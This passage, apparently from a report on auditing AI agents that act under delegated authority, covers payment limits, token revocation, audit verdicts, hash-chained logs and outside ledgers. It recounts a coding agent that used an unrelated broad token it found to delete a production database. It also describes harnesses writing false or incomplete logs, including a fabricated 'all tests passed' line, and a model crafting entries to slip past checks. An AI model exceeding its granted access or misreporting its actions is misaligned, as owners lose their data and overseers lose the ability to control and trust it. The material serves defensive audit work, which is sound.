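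The remedy Zhou and Zhang describe is a shared record of how much of the limit remains. Before a sub-agent pays, the system checks the remaining amount and reserves part of it in one indivisible step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last 8,000 euros. Each payment also keeps the same identifier if the agent tries again, so the bank can recognise a duplicate. This is established practice in distributed software, but it is less reliable with agents. After a timeout, ordinary software repeats the same request, whereas an agent may make a new plan and split the payment in two or use a different tool. The bank then has no matching identifier to help it detect the duplicate.

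The trail to the owner can break at several points. Tools often stand between an agent and the final service, and South reports that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, had not fully specified how a tool's server should authenticate to the service behind it. Companies often write their own solution. A gateway may also check a detailed agent token and then swap it for a simple key that an older system accepts. If the bank receives only that key, its log will identify only the gateway. The gateway's records are then the only link between the payment, the agent and the owner, so somebody has to keep them and match them to the bank's entries.

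In early September 2026, participants on the IETF working group's mailing list were discussing a new draft on verifiable delegation in which authority narrows along a chain of agents. They were also discussing how to bind an authorization to the exact details of a tool call.

### How revocation should spread

If the head of accounts payable withdraws the invoice agent's grant at noon, the sub-agents should lose their access too, but whether they do depends on how the bank checks tokens. If the bank checks each token with the authorization server, it will learn of the withdrawal at the next payment. If it only verifies the signature and expiry time, a token that expires at 12:10 will keep working for ten minutes after the withdrawal.

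Kasselman and colleagues would close this gap with notifications. Services can subscribe to messages about revoked sessions and raised risk levels. When a service receives one, it must enforce it "without undue delay" and stop relying on stored decisions. But subscription is optional, so an auditor should ask whether the bank has subscribed. South considers revocation largely unsolved for tokens that agents narrow offline, because there is no clear way to pass the owner's decision down a chain of tokens that the server did not issue.

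An agent may also hold permission from more than one source. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that treats delegation as a graph. Removing one link does not cut off a shared agent as long as another independent path of authority reaches it. This behavior is sensible if the treasury department also uses the payment sub-agent. But the head of accounts payable could then withdraw her grant, see the sub-agent still making payments and be unable to tell whether the revocation failed.

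Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential, however promptly, does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. If the bank's reply never arrived, the company does not know whether the payment went through, and blocking a second attempt will not help it find out. Until someone confirms the outcome with the bank, the company should count the amount against the monthly limit.

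South distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and everything attached to it. If a company retires an agent without de-provisioning it, the agent may keep its registration and trusted status with other systems, and someone could later reactivate it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Accounts from PocketOS and its hosting company agree on the main events.

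Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found a token that Crane had created to add and remove web domains, in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to make a single call that deleted the production volume and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

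In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. The request had a valid token, so Railway's system executed it as it would have executed a command from a developer or an automated script. The token gave access to everything in the account, the broadest access Railway offers.

The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that customers could not restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and customers could narrow a project token to one environment, but the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, since Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit a token to domain changes. A token for one project might therefore still have let the agent delete that project's data.

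When Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, confirms that the agent used a long-lived, account-wide token from a developer's machine. It also announces that customers can now undo such deletions within 48 hours, which limits the damage from an unauthorized deletion but does not change which tokens can trigger one.

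Under the six-part test, nobody had delegated the authority to make the deletion. The technical check passed even though nobody had granted the agent that token and the token's creator had meant it for domain changes.

Supporters of signed delegation can fairly reply that they propose a different kind of credential, since this token did not identify an agent and worked for anyone who held it. Kasselman and colleagues call such fixed keys "an antipattern for agent identity" and would give the language model no access to credentials. The incident is strong evidence against treating possession of a key as permission, but weaker evidence against tokens that name an agent and its owner. It also shows that the new credentials limit an agent only if someone removes the old keys from its reach. A company could issue perfect tokens to all its agents and still leave one old key in a file, where an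 agent might find and use it.

### Valid tokens that exceed the owner's grant

A properly issued delegation token can also permit more than the owner did. Zhou and Zhang use the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one recipient, Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential without error and would deliver anything to anyone. They state the condition for avoiding this as

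α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the policy the owner approved, and M(P) is the credentials and rules that put it into effect. E(M(P)) is everything those controls would allow, α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Everything the controls allow must be within what the owner permitted. If the invoice agent's token allows payments without restricting who receives them, and no other system checks the supplier, the controls allow a payment of 9,000 euros to an unknown company, which is outside ⟦P⟧.

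The condition covers what an agent could do as well as what it did. A month of payments might contain no violation only because the agent never encountered an unapproved supplier. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend evaluating both an agent's observed behaviour and the unauthorized effects that remain possible. In audit terms, the second evaluation concerns design effectiveness, which a clean payment history cannot establish.

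A token can specify what an agent may access more easily than what it may use that access for. South and colleagues distinguish the resources an agent may use from the tasks it may perform with them. Software can reliably enforce a rule that a folder is read-only, but open-ended tasks are hard to describe exactly, and South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too unreliable to use alone. They suggest that a model translate the owner's instruction into formal rules, which the owner then reviews and corrects. Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey go further and select a token's scope by comparing the scope's meaning with the task. Cryptography can stop anyone from widening that scope later, but it gives no protection if the model chose too wide a scope at the start.

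The agent's choice of plan also affects how much access it needs. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that analyses approved records locally with one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. The second agent may need every permission in its token, so an auditor looking for unused permissions would find none, even though the token is broader than the task required.

### Short-lived, narrow and revocable grants

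Defenders of delegation credentials accept most of these problems but argue that grants should be short-lived, narrow and easy to withdraw. A stolen token is less useful to a thief if it expires in ten minutes than if it lasts for years. Kasselman and colleagues treat short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation, because access lapses unless the system renews it. South adds limits on the number of uses, since an agent can do a great deal in ten minutes. A token good for 20 payments of up to 10,000 euros caps the loss at 200,000 euros, even if the bank never learns that the token was revoked. Some credentials are narrower still and are tied to a single transaction.

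Railway now recommends a similar arrangement. A customer signs in through the browser, chooses which workspaces and projects an agent's software may access, and receives short-lived tokens that are not stored in a file. These restrictions would keep an agent out of other projects, but it can still use a permitted tool on the wrong data within a permitted project. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in concluding that, with a fixed set of tools, it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue".

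Narrow grants also require many more decisions. If the head of accounts payable had to consent to a new token every ten minutes, she would soon approve them without reading. South proposes that she or an administrator approve a policy once and let the system issue tokens under it. This is workable, but each token is then evidence only that the server applied the policy. The evidence that she delegated anything is the record of her approval of the policy, so the auditor still needs the written records that credentials seemed to replace.

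Expiry dates alone do not end an agent's access when its owner leaves. South and colleagues explain that the designers of OAuth wanted access to continue while the user was absent. An authorization server can therefore renew a ten-minute token repeatedly under a grant that lasts until December. They recommend connecting agents' access to the systems that already update staff accounts when people join, move or leave, and describe experimental work on listing an agent there with its owners. Without such a connection, the head of accounts payable could resign in June and the server would keep issuing valid tokens in her name until December.

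## The case for records the agent's operator does not write

Suppose the invoice agent made 2,450 payments in March with valid tokens and one more through an old bank password that nobody had removed. The company's claim about March would be false even though every token passed inspection. Zhao argues that an auditor cannot rule out such a payment using only records that the agent and its own team wrote.

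### Fixing the claim before checking it

A company might claim that "a person approves every external email" without saying which policy defines approval, which emails and which period the claim covers, or where an auditor should look. Zhao calls a claim auditable if the parties have fixed these points and the rule for reaching a verdict in advance, and the auditor can obtain the records. The definition adapts the conditions that accountants check before they agree to give an independent opinion on someone else's statement.

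The table applies the definition to the email agent in Zhao's worked case and to the invoice agent.

| To fix in advance | Email agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7: a user must first approve a grant that names the recipient and identifies the attachment | Supplier payments policy, version 4 |
| Actions and period | External emails with attachments, March | All payments by the agent, 1 to 31 March |
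| Records and their writers | Agent log (the agent's side), grant log (authorization server), delivery log (mail gateway) | Agent log (harness), grant log (authorization server), statement (bank) |
| Decision rule | Every delivery must match a grant | Every payment must match a grant, and the total must not exceed 5 million euros |

If the company could settle these points in April, it could pick whichever version of the policy its agent happened to follow, or leave out a log that contains an exception. An auditable claim can still be false, because the definition only ensures that someone could find out if it is.

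Zhao applies the method to six claims that companies commonly make. When a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", for example, a buyer should ask which record the agent does not write. Current guidance has a gap for claims about approval gates. Draft documentation templates from NIST, the US standards agency, leave entire systems to future work, so they have no defined field for recording which gate was in force.

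Claims that rest on a test score need the same treatment. Zhao's example is a benchmark, built by some of the same researchers, for methods that detect agents with more access than their tasks need. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources and scores each method from 0 to 1, with misses and false alarms both lowering the score. One set of rules scores 0.654 overall, but flagging every configuration scores 0.601, and on two of the six sources the rules do slightly worse than flagging everything. A company could truthfully say that it screens its agents with a benchmarked detector and still have little reason to trust the results. Zhao advises buyers to ask for the score on each source, a trivial baseline to compare it with, and the version tested.

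### Three possible verdicts

Under Zhao's method, "supported" means the records rule out any violation in the period, and "contradicted" means they establish at least one. If they do neither, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor should name the record that would have settled the question.

The third verdict appears in earlier work. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) treats each fact in a log as true, false or unknown, and lists reasons why a fact may be unknown, such as another site holding it or the log lacking a whole past event. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "undecidable" for single actions by AI agents, and Zhao extends it to claims about a whole period.

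### Why the same records must get the same verdict

Zhao proves the main results in a simplified model. The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that did not happen. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway or authorization server run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. If the server records an approval from a signed-in account, Zhao assumes the account's holder gave it.

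Two different versions of March could produce the same agent log. In the first, the invoice agent makes 2,450 payments, all within its grant. In the second, it also sends 9,000 euros to a supplier outside the approved list and does not log the payment. A decision rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict for both versions. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent made the extra payment, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so a rule that never returns a wrong verdict must return "undecidable".

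In symbols, let R(w) be the records that the rule reads in history w, and let f be the rule. Then

R(w₁) = R(w₂) implies f(R(w₁)) = f(R(w₂)).

If the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂, f must return "undecidable" to avoid being wrong in one of them.

Neither a more experienced auditor nor a more capable AI model could overcome this limitation, because both would be reading the same log. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a similar argument about missing fields. If a log records only that an agent sent something, nobody can determine from it whether protected data left the company, because that depends on the message's contents and destination.

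### Refuting a claim takes one action

Suppose the bank statement shows a payment, the records establish that the agent made it, and the grant log contains no grant that covers it. Under the model, the payment happened, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing. Any grant for it would be in the grant log, because that log is complete and the audited party cannot remove entries. The payment therefore had no grant in every history that fits these records, so the claim about March is false even if all the agent's other payments were authorized.

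This proof fails if the grant log has gaps, since the grant might have been in the missing part. This benefits careless operators. If a company loses its grant log, nobody can use that log to show that its agent acted without a grant, so the verdict changes from "contradicted" to "undecidable". Zhao has the auditor report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, but leaves open whether the absence of a record should ever count as a violation.

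### Supporting a claim takes much more

To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out every history in which the agent broke the policy. Zhao uses the argument from identical records to work out what this requires.

An audit can reach the verdict "supported" only if independent records cover the agent's actions. If the agent could have broken the policy without changing any independent record, then even when it complied, the same records would fit a history in which it also made a prohibited payment that the audited party left out of its log.

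*AS 1105*, the PCAOB's evidence standard for audits of US public companies, distinguishes the assertion that recorded transactions occurred from the assertion that the accounts include every transaction they should. To test completeness, an auditor starts from an outside source and looks for each item in the books. For the invoice agent, the auditor would take each payment on the bank statement and look for it in the agent log. Checking the log's entries against the statement tests whether the logged payments occurred.

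If the policy requires human approval, the independent records must also show that a person approved what the agent actually did. Suppose the head of accounts payable must approve the amount and supplier of a payment, but the server records only "payment approved, 10:04". This entry would be the same whether she approved 900 euros to one supplier or 9,000 to another. An entry written only by the agent's own interface is no better, because the audited party controls it. Kasselman and colleagues' draft on agent identity states that a confirmation in the agent's interface is not authorisation by itself and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. Zhao wants that draft's minimum audit fields to include the exact details that each approval covers.

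Proof that nobody altered a log cannot replace either of these. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so a later change to one entry breaks the links that follow. But if the agent never logs a payment, the chain joins the entry before it to the entry after it, and, as *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) puts it, "a line never written leaves no gap in a chain". Signatures have the same limit, as do checkpoints stored with an outsider, because both cover only the entries that the agent's team submitted. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, in which the hash chain check passed for all 28 records that the researchers had made false, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

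These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A company could meet all of them for the payments that pass through its gateway and still lack support, because the agent might have another way to pay.

### The email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao works through the method using a hypothetical case with illustrative records. A firm claims that its agent followed policy P-7 for every external email with an attachment in March.

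| State | Evidence | Finding | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's list of tools and its approval settings | March claim undecidable | Records of the emails and the grants |
| B | Email tx-19: the agent, server and gateway logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server records the user's approval | This email complies | Already settled |
| C | Email tx-23: the interface logged a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the complete grant log has no grant for it | This email violates P-7, and the March claim is contradicted | Already settled |
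| D | Email tx-31: the agent log names no grant and lacks the identifier that links it to other records, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email | The server's log for that hour |
| E | A signed, hash-chained agent log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email | A gateway record of which software or person sent it |

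Even if the settings in state A required approval for every email, the auditor would not know what the agent sent, because settings do not record what is sent. In state B, three separately written records of one email match, which is strong evidence about that email but no evidence about the rest of the month.

P-7 requires a grant, and the complete server log shows that there was none for tx-23. A real person may still have clicked "confirm" and wanted the agent to send the email, and Zhao leaves intent and responsibility open. Zhao finds only that the email broke the policy, which is enough to contradict the claim about March.

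An auditor would be wrong to report tx-31 as a violation too just because no surviving record shows a grant for it. An intact log establishes that tx-23 had no grant, but the log that could have established this for tx-31 is gone, so a grant may have existed. If the firm recovered the server's log for that hour and found a matching grant, the email could comply.

If both problems arose in the same month, the lost hour could also weaken the finding on tx-23, because the missing part of the log might have contained a grant for that email. The auditor would have to show that the gap began after the agent sent tx-23, or that the server could not have issued the grant during that hour.

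The agent may have sent the fourth email in state E outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The email therefore does not prove that the agent concealed something, and if a person sent it, it has no bearing on a claim about the agent. The server holds no matching grant, so evidence that the agent sent the email would establish another violation, provided the server's log is complete.

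Even without tx-23, the firm could not call its claim supported until someone had matched every March delivery in the gateway log to a grant.

### Independent of whom?

In the model, another team in the same company counts as an independent writer. This is reasonable when an internal auditor is checking the team that runs the agent, as long as that team cannot edit the gateway's log. But a customer has reason to treat the whole company as the audited party, and the company wrote both the gateway log and the agent log. By Zhao's own result on coverage, the customer then cannot get beyond "undecidable" without a record from outside the company, even if the same evidence can support the claim for an internal auditor.

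Even an internal auditor would want to know whether anyone on the agent's team has administrator rights on the gateway, and whether one manager could order changes to both logs. Dai and colleagues say a ledger the operator controls is only "a consistency check" unless someone else holds a copy. In their tests, the AI model's provider held one.

A bank statement comes from outside the company but may pass through it on the way to the auditor. In that case, PCAOB rules require the auditor to find out how the company received and handled the information, and to test either whether the company modified it or whether the controls over it work. According to PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025), this requirement applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

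In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a way to get outside records for other kinds of action. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. A gateway run by the agent's operator does not qualify as a signer. Figuera acknowledges that an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, that a service could collude with the operator, and that a log could return some valid receipts while withholding others. Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

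The invoice agent is an easier case because banks record payments anyway. An agent that changes purchase orders in the company's own system sends nothing to anyone outside it, so the best available record of its work may come from another team in the same company.

### Ways round the gateway

A gateway's log covers only the actions that pass through the gateway. A full record therefore requires what security engineers call complete mediation, which means that every access to a protected object must go through the control that authorises it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes this principle from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder and adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists as a limitation that its recorder does not capture actions that bypass the gateway.

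Builders can be wrong about whether such a bypass exists. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for AI agents, first claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system went through a control. It withdrew the claim after a new measurement found 59 paths, 43 of which went through a control. An auditor who had accepted the original figure would have treated the gateway's log as complete.

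*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes three safeguards that an auditor could look for:

- A tool scans the agent's configuration and reports a failure if the agent has built-in tools that overlap with those behind the gateway.
- The agent runs on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway.
- The gateway holds all the passwords and keys, so a tool that avoids it has nothing to log in with.

*aiAuthZ* rates the last of these the strongest. It would have stopped the March payment made with the old bank password, as long as the agent had no access to a copy of the password. The auditor can also test the arrangement by trying to send a small payment from the agent's machine without using the gateway.

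Numbering helps with a different problem, entries that go missing after the gateway has handled an action. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which each recorder numbers its entries consecutively, so a missing entry leaves a gap. This works only on the channels the recorder monitors, because an action on any other channel never gets a number.

Zhao also accepts a record of effects in place of a gateway log. For payments this is the better choice, because every payment from the company's account appears on the bank statement, whichever route the instruction took. The auditor still must find out which accounts the agent could reach, because a statement for one account does not include payments from another or purchases on a company card.

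### Small errors, samples and chains of agents

Zhao's proofs concern claims about every action, so a single payment of 12 euros without a grant would contradict the claim for a month in which the agent correctly paid out 4.9 million euros. Financial auditors normally ask whether an error is large enough to matter. A company could write a tolerance into the decision rule in advance, such as no more than five payments without a grant, but Zhao does not work out how this would change the results.

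Checking a random sample of payments can put a likely upper limit on how many lacked a grant, but it can't show that every payment had one. Suppose an auditor picks 300 payments at random from a complete bank statement that lists 2,450 for the month, and finds a valid grant for each. The auditor can then be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the month's payments, or some two dozen, lacked a grant. That result might satisfy a company that had set a tolerance of 2%.

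When no single log is complete, statisticians can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from every log, using a method that biologists developed for counting animals. Suppose the agent log contains 2,000 payments, the gateway log contains 1,800, and 1,500 appear in both. The gateway recorded three quarters of the payments in the agent log. If it also recorded three quarters of all payments, the total is 2,400. Since 2,300 payments appear in at least one log, about 100 appear in neither.

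This estimate assumes that the two logs lose records independently of each other and of what the payment was. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* tests what happens when such assumptions fail. The method's intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time when the logs shared exact identifiers, but only 19% of the time when the chance of losing a record depended on the action. An agent or team that hides its violations causes that kind of loss, so the method is better suited to faulty logging than to concealment. It also estimates only how many actions are missing, so the auditor would still not know whether any of them had a grant.

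Zhao explicitly excludes responsibility across chains of delegating agents, so the method does not cover tracing a sub-agent's payment back to the head of accounts payable. It also does not cover policies that depend on meaning, such as a rule that payments be "reasonable".

The method is also untested, as Zhao states, but the paper outlines a possible test. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete fields, entries or the independent record, and sign the trimmed log again. They would then count correct verdicts, correct uses of "undecidable" and false accusations, and measure how long each check took. Until someone does this, nobody knows how often auditors applying the method to real records would reach a useful verdict rather than "undecidable".

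In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) uses Zhao's result to argue that checks on a record's format cannot establish that the record is true, and constructs a false record that passes all of them. Brandes also points out that Zhao leaves open what the record of an individual decision should contain. A grant can show that the head of accounts payable said yes without showing which rule she applied or why the case needed her judgment.

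### Replies to three objections

One objection to Zhao's approach is that a person should approve every action. Zhao replies that people who approve actions one at a time may come to trust the system too readily, and that an auditor can also check a grant for a defined batch. For example, the head of accounts payable could use the authorization server to approve a list of 60 invoices, with the supplier and amount of each, and an auditor could compare every resulting payment with that list. The reply works for invoices because the company knows the details beforehand, but it is less convincing for an agent that decides what to do as it goes along.

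Another objection is that the EU AI Act already requires logging for high-risk systems. Zhao answers that Article 12 requires events to be recorded but does not specify which records settle a particular claim or who should write them.

Zhao answers the most important practical objection, that a signed, tamper-evident log is enough, by pointing out that such a log cannot show an event that never entered it. The logic is sound, but "undecidable" here means only that the records do not exclude a violation, however unlikely one is. Auditors do not usually demand certainty. The PCAOB lets them use information that a company produced if they test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over these. If another team controls the payment software, and that software sends a payment only after writing the log entry, the agent's team can no longer leave a payment out. What everyone calls the agent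 log then has, in Zhao's terms, an independent writer.

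## Can an agent's own log be relied on?

The most detailed account of what an AI agent did is usually the log its own harness wrote. For the invoice agent, that log might show which purchase order the agent matched to each invoice and why it rejected others, while the bank's statement shows only the payments. An auditor therefore has good reason to use the log, but people disagree about whether protecting it against later changes is enough to make it reliable.

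Much current guidance focuses on protecting logs. Kasselman and colleagues' draft requires tamper-evident records, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks companies that deploy agents for tamper-evidence and log protection. *AUDITA* (2026) mentions another IETF draft, for agent records with a single writer, a hash chain and an optional signature. Nian and colleagues rank signed records as the strongest kind because outsiders can verify them "without relying on the original system".

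Dai and colleagues argue that an auditor needs an account from a second writer, however well the log is protected and however carefully it is read. They call a record that only the harness wrote "hearsay", after the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove what it did.

### Hash chains and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, while even a one-character change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a code. In a hash chain, the software computes each new code from the entry and the code before it:

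hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here is a chain of three payments, with invented codes that are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:02, 4,200 euros to Adler | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2. 10:05, 7,900 euros to Brandt | a3f1 | 77c0 |
| 3. 10:09, 1,150 euros to Costa | 77c0 | d92e |

Suppose someone later changes the 7,900 in entry 2 to 2,900. An auditor who recomputes the codes will get 41be for that entry instead of the 77c0 stored in the table, which reveals the change. But anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the codes for entries 2 and 3, and the new chain will pass the same check. To catch this, the auditor needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of the original last code, d92e, held by someone outside the agent's team.

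A digital signature can also protect log entries. The signer computes it from the entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. This stops outsiders from forging entries, but a harness that holds the key can still sign false ones.

Suppose the agent also paid 9,000 euros to an unapproved supplier at 10:07, and the harness dropped that event before writing it to the log. Entry 3 still follows entry 2, every code is the same as in the table, the checkpoint matches, and the signatures on the three entries verify. This is the example behind Zhao's proof that a log's integrity cannot establish its completeness.

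| What happened | Hash chain alone | Chain plus an up-to-date outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited one entry | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edited an entry and recomputed the later codes | Missed | Detected |
| The newest entries were lost | Missed | Detected |
| The harness never wrote the event | Missed | Missed |
| The harness wrote a false entry | Missed | Missed |

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes that a log can lose its newest entries without breaking any link between the remaining ones. Some published designs write audit records separately from the action, or let the agent continue when logging fails. In these designs, entries are most likely to go missing when the system is under stress. Alternatively, the software that checks each tool call can withhold its answer until it has safely stored a record. Every call it answers is then recorded first, but a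 payment that bypasses the software can still go unrecorded.

Signatures also help honest operators. *AUDITA* describes PeerReview, an earlier system in which networked computers sign their messages into tamper-evident logs and witnesses audit the logs. Under this system, a false accusation against a computer that behaved correctly can always be refuted. This result depends on outside witnesses as well as signed logs, so it doesn't support relying on a signed log alone.

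### Logs that were wrong although their seals were valid

Dai and colleagues published their study in September 2026 and later revised it to add runs from November. They ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, such as finding and fixing the fault that makes a program's test fail. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. Each run lasted at most seven minutes. They did 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they used with only three of the harnesses.

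The researchers also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. Language models read the code and had to cite the file for each verdict. Models from two vendors agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, and neither vendor's models found a framework that met the test. No person rechecked the verdicts on this property, and the sample excludes closed-source products.

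To test hash chains, the team modified a harness called aider to write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, which said that all the tests passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should have, because nobody changed the logs after aider wrote them.

Logs also had gaps when nobody interfered. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects them and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the model's reply nor the rejection. It also doesn't save the exchange when it rejects a call for containing a setting it doesn't accept. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 19 of 28 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, and 37 of 412 calls were missing in total.

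SWE-agent had refused nearly all of these calls, so the logs mostly lacked attempts rather than actions that took effect. A missing refused call matters less for the invoice agent's monthly total than a missing payment would. But an auditor who wants to know whether the agent ever tried to pay an unapproved supplier also needs the refused calls.

The gaps also depended on the model. With the same harness and tasks, the researchers' automatic check found misleading SWE-agent logs in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. A company that tests its log and then changes the model should therefore test the log again. Only 33 of the 365 unaltered logs the team compared with an outside record would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

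### Careful reading is a weak check

To test whether an experienced reader could notice that something is wrong with a log, the researchers took 115 logs and altered a copy of each in one place, by removing, changing or adding an entry. They refined the alterations until a model that saw both copies side by side could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. Three models then judged single copies. Twenty human volunteers did the same, with three people judging each copy and the majority deciding.

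| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five clean logs. If 50 of a company's 1,000 logs were altered and these rates held, Gemini would flag about 43 of the altered logs and nearly 400 clean ones. Claude would flag 24 altered logs and 49 clean ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be false. The volunteers were the researchers' acquaintances, and trained auditors might do better. Cruder alterations would also be easier to spot.

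Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the team asked Claude directly whether each of aider's logs was faithful, it called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged more of the honest logs than of the incomplete ones. Claude did much better on the invented sentence, which reported a test run although the log contained no output from one. It flagged the sentence in all 14 logs. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those logs, but also 11 of the 14 honest ones. Yet when the team asked Claude only what had happened in the agent's run, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time.

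The same logs were very useful for diagnosis. With the log, the three models correctly named the fault in the program in 74% to 91% of the main runs, compared with 17% or less from the final code alone. But each model overstated how often something other than the agent's own words supported its answer, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who uses a model to review logs should therefore not accept its statement that the evidence is corroborated.

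### What an outside record caught

Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the programs the harness started and the files it changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's log. Any ledger item missing from the log was an omission, and any item found only in the log was a fabrication or a changed entry.

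For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team fixed the comparison rules before any logs existed. The two checks caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for false entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions flagged 15 of those logs, but only for tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped.

Getting to zero false alarms took some work. In an earlier test, the rules named in advance flagged 37 of 115 clean logs, mostly because a run's last output never goes back to the model and so was missing from that part of the ledger. After the researchers added exemptions for this and similar cases, one clean log was still flagged. A company that compares its invoice agent's log with a bank statement should expect similar false alarms at first, for example because the bank books a payment a day after the agent sends it.

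The team then gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would get past them. Its 65 attempts with new text all failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence got past the original check, which tested only whether the ledger contained that text. A revised rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round. An auditor who checked only that the bank had made a payment like the one in the log could be fooled in the same way, because two identical log entries could both match one payment of 2,000 euros. The auditor therefore has to match each bank payment to a single entry.

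A harness can give false information to the model as well as to the log. In another experiment, the researchers changed the result of a failed test to a pass before it reached either one. The ledger's copy of the model's messages then contained the same false result. But the ledger had separately recorded the test program's failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. Similarly, a harness could falsely report to the invoice agent that a supplier is on the approved list. The log and the model's messages would agree, and only the purchasing department's list would show the error.

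The ledger did not check the prompts that the harness wrote. For a run's final output, it recorded only whether the program had reported success. It also depended on the harness having no other route to the model, which the team enforced in the GPT-5.5 runs by isolating the network.

The study provides good evidence that a second record can show whether a coding agent's log matches what happened. It did not test delegated authority, because none of the tasks involved an owner, a grant or a spending limit. If the invoice agent paid 9,000 euros, a ledger of this kind could show that the agent made the request, but not whether the head of accounts payable had authorised the payment.

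### What a log has to contain

Even a truthful and complete log may lack the details an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al., April 2026) sets out five conditions for an audit to reach a defensible verdict. The last column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a payment without the amount |
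| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that the bank refused 18,000 euros before the agent sent two payments of 9,000 |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The log doesn't identify the supplier |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names a sub-agent but not the agent that instructed it |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Staff can edit entries without leaving a trace |

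They prove a simple result about policy checkability. Let F be the set of fields that a policy π requires, and L the log. If some field in F is missing from every entry that could help to decide the policy, then

π(L) = ⊥

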